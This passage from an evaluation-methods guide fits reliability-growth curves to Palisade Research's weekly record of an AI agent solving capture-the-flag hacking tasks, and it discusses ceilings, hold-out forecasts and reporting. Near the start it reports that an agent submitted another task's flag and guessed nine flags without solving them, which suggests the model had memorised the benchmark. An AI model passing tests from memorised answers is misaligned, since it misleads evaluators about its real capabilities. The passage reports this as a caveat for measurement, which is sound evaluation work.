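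Some of the solved tasks may not be discoveries. The team noticed that an agent working on one task had visited another task's website and submitted the other task's flag, which suggested that the model had seen parts of the benchmark in training. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of these took only a turn or two and may have been easy. The suite also contains two identical tasks, which the team counted separately to stay consistent with earlier research.

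The starting point also affects the curve's shape. Counted from the baseline, the weekly gains are 12, 13, 11 and 5. If the evaluator treats the baseline's 40 tasks as the first batch of discoveries, the gains become 40, 12, 13, 11 and 5, and the curve is concave except that the third gain is one task larger than the second. The fits below leave the baseline out for both models, so they describe what agent design added, which could be at most 45 tasks.

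Effort is the weakest part of the record because it is measured only in weeks. Nobody published the hours worked, and the later weeks may have used much more computation, since the final agent had five attempts and 30 turns per task. The number of weeks is also uncertain, because Petrov and Volkov later described the same work as five weeks of elicitation.

On the same benchmark, Wei and colleagues measured effort by the number of attempts. Their agent solved about 20 of 36 test tasks on its first attempt. It then rewrote its prompt after each failure and solved 5.0 more on the second attempt, 1.7 on the third, and less than one on each later attempt. The resulting curve is concave almost throughout, even though the prompts kept changing. It doesn't contradict Palisade's, because solving 20 tasks on the first attempt would hide a small learning phase, and rewriting a prompt is a much smaller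 change than redesigning the agent.

Before fitting either curve, an evaluator might give the concave and S shapes even odds. The team was still building its agent during the logged period, which favours an S shape, but it started from an existing scaffold and techniques that other researchers had already described, which favours a concave one.

### The record week by week

The last column applies the grouped Laplace factor to all the weeks so far.

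| Week | Tasks solved | New tasks | Total above baseline | Laplace factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 52 | 12 | 12 | |
| 2 | 65 | 13 | 25 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 76 | 11 | 36 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 81 | 5 | 41 | −1.6 |

After two weeks the factor is positive, so the exponential model has no finite total. After three weeks it is barely negative, so the model has a finite total, but that total depends on a difference of one or two tasks. Palisade Research described the improvement as steady, which is fair for these three weeks. Even after week four, the factor is within the range of −2 to 2 that a constant pace would usually produce.

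An evaluator who stopped at week three to forecast week four would have got the following results by least squares.

| Fit to weeks 1 to 3 | Exponential | Delayed S-shaped | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error over the three weeks | 0.5 | 1.6 | |
| Total above baseline | About 370 | 46 | At most 45 |
| Forecast for the end of week 4 | 47 | 41 | 41 |

The exponential curve fitted the data better than the delayed model, but the delayed model's forecast was more accurate and almost exactly right. The exponential curve's total is also almost arbitrary, because any total from about 200 to infinity gives a squared error between 0.5 and 0.7.

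That success is less impressive than it looks. Adding the baseline to the exponential forecast gives 87 solved tasks, but the suite has 85. The team had been solving about 12 tasks a week and had only 9 left, so the pace had to fall in week four whatever the testers had learned. The delayed model predicts a slowdown after any steady stretch, so it would have predicted this one too.

With all four weeks, the two models still give different totals.

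| Fit to weeks 1 to 4 | Exponential | Delayed S-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Total, least squares | 80 | 46 |
| Squared error | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Total, maximum likelihood | 69 | 46 |
| Approximate 95% interval for that total | 41 to infinity | 41 to 65 |
| New tasks expected in each week (actual: 12, 13, 11, 5) | 14.0, 11.1, 8.9, 7.1 | 11.2, 14.7, 9.8, 5.4 |

The maximum-likelihood fits use the weekly counts. If the evaluator instead places every discovery in the middle of its week, the exponential total is about 72. A shift that large from a minor choice of method suggests that four weekly points constrain the curve only loosely.

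The delayed model's squared error is now a quarter of the concave model's, but squared errors on a running count exaggerate the evidence. The record is only 1.9 times as probable under the delayed model as under the concave one, an AIC difference of 1.3. An evaluator who started at even odds would now consider an S shape about twice as likely as a concave curve. One who started at two to one in favour of a concave curve would end up close to even.

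Ohba's inflection model gives a total of about 45 and a β of about 3.8. Its likelihood-ratio statistic against the exponential is 1.6, below the 2.71 needed to reject the exponential, so this test doesn't establish whether the curve is concave or S-shaped either.

The delayed model's estimate of the total was nearly right here, but on Tandem's Release 1 it missed nearly all the defects still to be found. Neither record is much help in deciding which model to prefer in general. Palisade's suite ran out of tasks, whereas there was no fixed limit on the number of defects in Tandem's program.

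### Imposing a known ceiling

The exponential model's estimated total of 69 is impossible, since only 45 tasks were available. An evaluator who knows the suite's size can fix the total at 45 and estimate only the detection rate. She can then check whether that rate is constant, in which case testers should solve about the same share of the remaining tasks every week.

| Week | Unsolved at the start | Newly solved | Share solved |
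|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 12 | 27% |
| 2 | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

The share doubled over the four weeks, although the easiest tasks had presumably been solved first. If we fix the total at 45 and treat each task as either solved or unsolved at the end, the AIC difference grows from 1.3 to 5.6, and the data are about 16 times as probable under the delayed model as under the exponential.

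This is evidence that the detection rate rose, but it doesn't establish that the curve bends upward. An evaluator can test for each by fitting the inflection model with the same ceiling. The test of β = 0, a constant rate, gives a statistic of 6.0, well above the threshold of 2.71. The test of β = 1, where the inflection point first appears, gives about 2.0, below the threshold of 3.84. The record is therefore still compatible with a concave curve and a rising detection rate. The weekly gains suggest the same, because they increased only once, from 12 to 13.

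The evidence for a rising rate also depends on the tasks being independent. If discoveries came in batches of about three, the statistic of 6.0 would fall to about 2.0, below its threshold. Even a real rise may have little to do with learning, because a week of five attempts per task involves more search than a week of single attempts.

With the ceiling imposed, the two models give similar forecasts. An evaluator who imposed it after week three would have forecast 3.3 more tasks in week four with the exponential model and 4.8 with the delayed model. The team gained 5. The forecasts are too close for one week's result to show which model is better, so most of the delayed model's earlier advantage came from fitting the exponential model without the suite's size as a limit.

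The ceiling depends partly on which tasks a team chooses to count. Of the benchmark's 100 tasks, Google DeepMind scored a model on 81, Palisade used 85, Wei and colleagues kept 90, and *unix-ctf* (2026) counts them all. The teams also disagree about individual tasks. Wei and colleagues excluded task 1 because of missing files, but Palisade's agent solved it in a repaired copy of the benchmark. Palisade excluded task 62 because it needs an unavailable Internet resource, but Wei and colleagues kept it and used a failed run on it to illustrate an agent stuck in a loop.

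An evaluator should always use the number of tasks as an upper limit, and cut off any estimate or interval that goes past it. Fixing the total at that number is a stronger step, because it assumes that the model could solve every task with enough elicitation. It is reasonable when three conditions hold:

- the suite stayed the same throughout the work
- somebody has checked that every task can be solved with the files and servers provided
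- the model has already solved most tasks of each kind, so the rest are unlikely to be far beyond it

Palisade's record comes close to meeting them. The final agent solved every task in three of the six categories and missed one in reverse engineering, one in cryptography and two in forensics. If some of those four were impossible, the ceiling would be lower and the share solved each week would have risen even faster. So the evidence for a rising rate doesn't depend on the last four being solvable.

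In the six-day log from the first section, by contrast, the engineer had solved 21 of 80 tasks, and nobody knew how many of the other 59 the model could ever do. Fixing the total at 80 would have assumed that the model could eventually do them all, which was what she was trying to find out. She should estimate the total instead, with 80 as an upper limit.

An agent that has solved 81 of 85 school-level tasks may still have a lot of room to improve on harder ones, and Turtayev and colleagues recommended harder task suites for future work.

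### Reporting an undecided shape

When the tests don't determine the curve's shape, an evaluator should report both estimates and what she knows about their reliability. The entry for Palisade's record might look like this.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Record | 41 tasks above a baseline of 40, after four weeks on 85 tasks; hours unknown |
| Totals above baseline | 69 if exponential, 46 if delayed S-shaped, and 45 at most |
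| Remaining on this suite | At most 4 under either shape |
| Evidence on shape | AIC favours the delayed model by 1.3, or by 5.6 with the ceiling imposed; no clear inflection point |
| Hold-out test on week 4 | Exponential predicted 11 new tasks and the delayed model 5; the team gained 5 |
| Hold-out test with the ceiling imposed | Exponential predicted 3.3 and the delayed model 4.8 |
| Share of spurious failures | Not measured |
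| Changes during the record | Models, attempts per task and turns per task |

She should give the hold-out errors in new tasks, since the exponential's error in week four was only 16% of the running count.

Measuring the share of spurious failures would take little time here, because four unsolved tasks with five attempts each leave only 20 failed transcripts to read. She should report the share alongside a comparison with plain repetition. Wei and colleagues credited prompt rewriting with reducing failures caused by badly formatted output from 2.9 tasks to 0.2 over ten rounds, but these failures also fell from 2.4 to 0.1 over ten plain repetitions with the original prompt. A formatting slip is often random, so a second try may remove it even with the same prompt.

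With the ceiling imposed, the exponential model predicts 1.5 more tasks in a fifth week and the delayed model predicts 2.2. No result between zero and four would distinguish the models, so another week on the same suite would not show which curve shape fits better. The forecasts after week three were further apart, at 11 and 5, but 11 was impossible because only nine tasks were left.

She could learn more from two other experiments. She could rerun the baseline and each of the four weekly versions of the agent with the same model, five attempts per task and the same token limit. This would take 2,125 attempts and show whether the design changes alone made later versions better at solving the tasks that earlier ones had missed. She could also move to a harder suite, log the hours from the first day, and see whether discoveries start slowly again. If the team already knows how to work with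 the model, most of the early delay should be gone.
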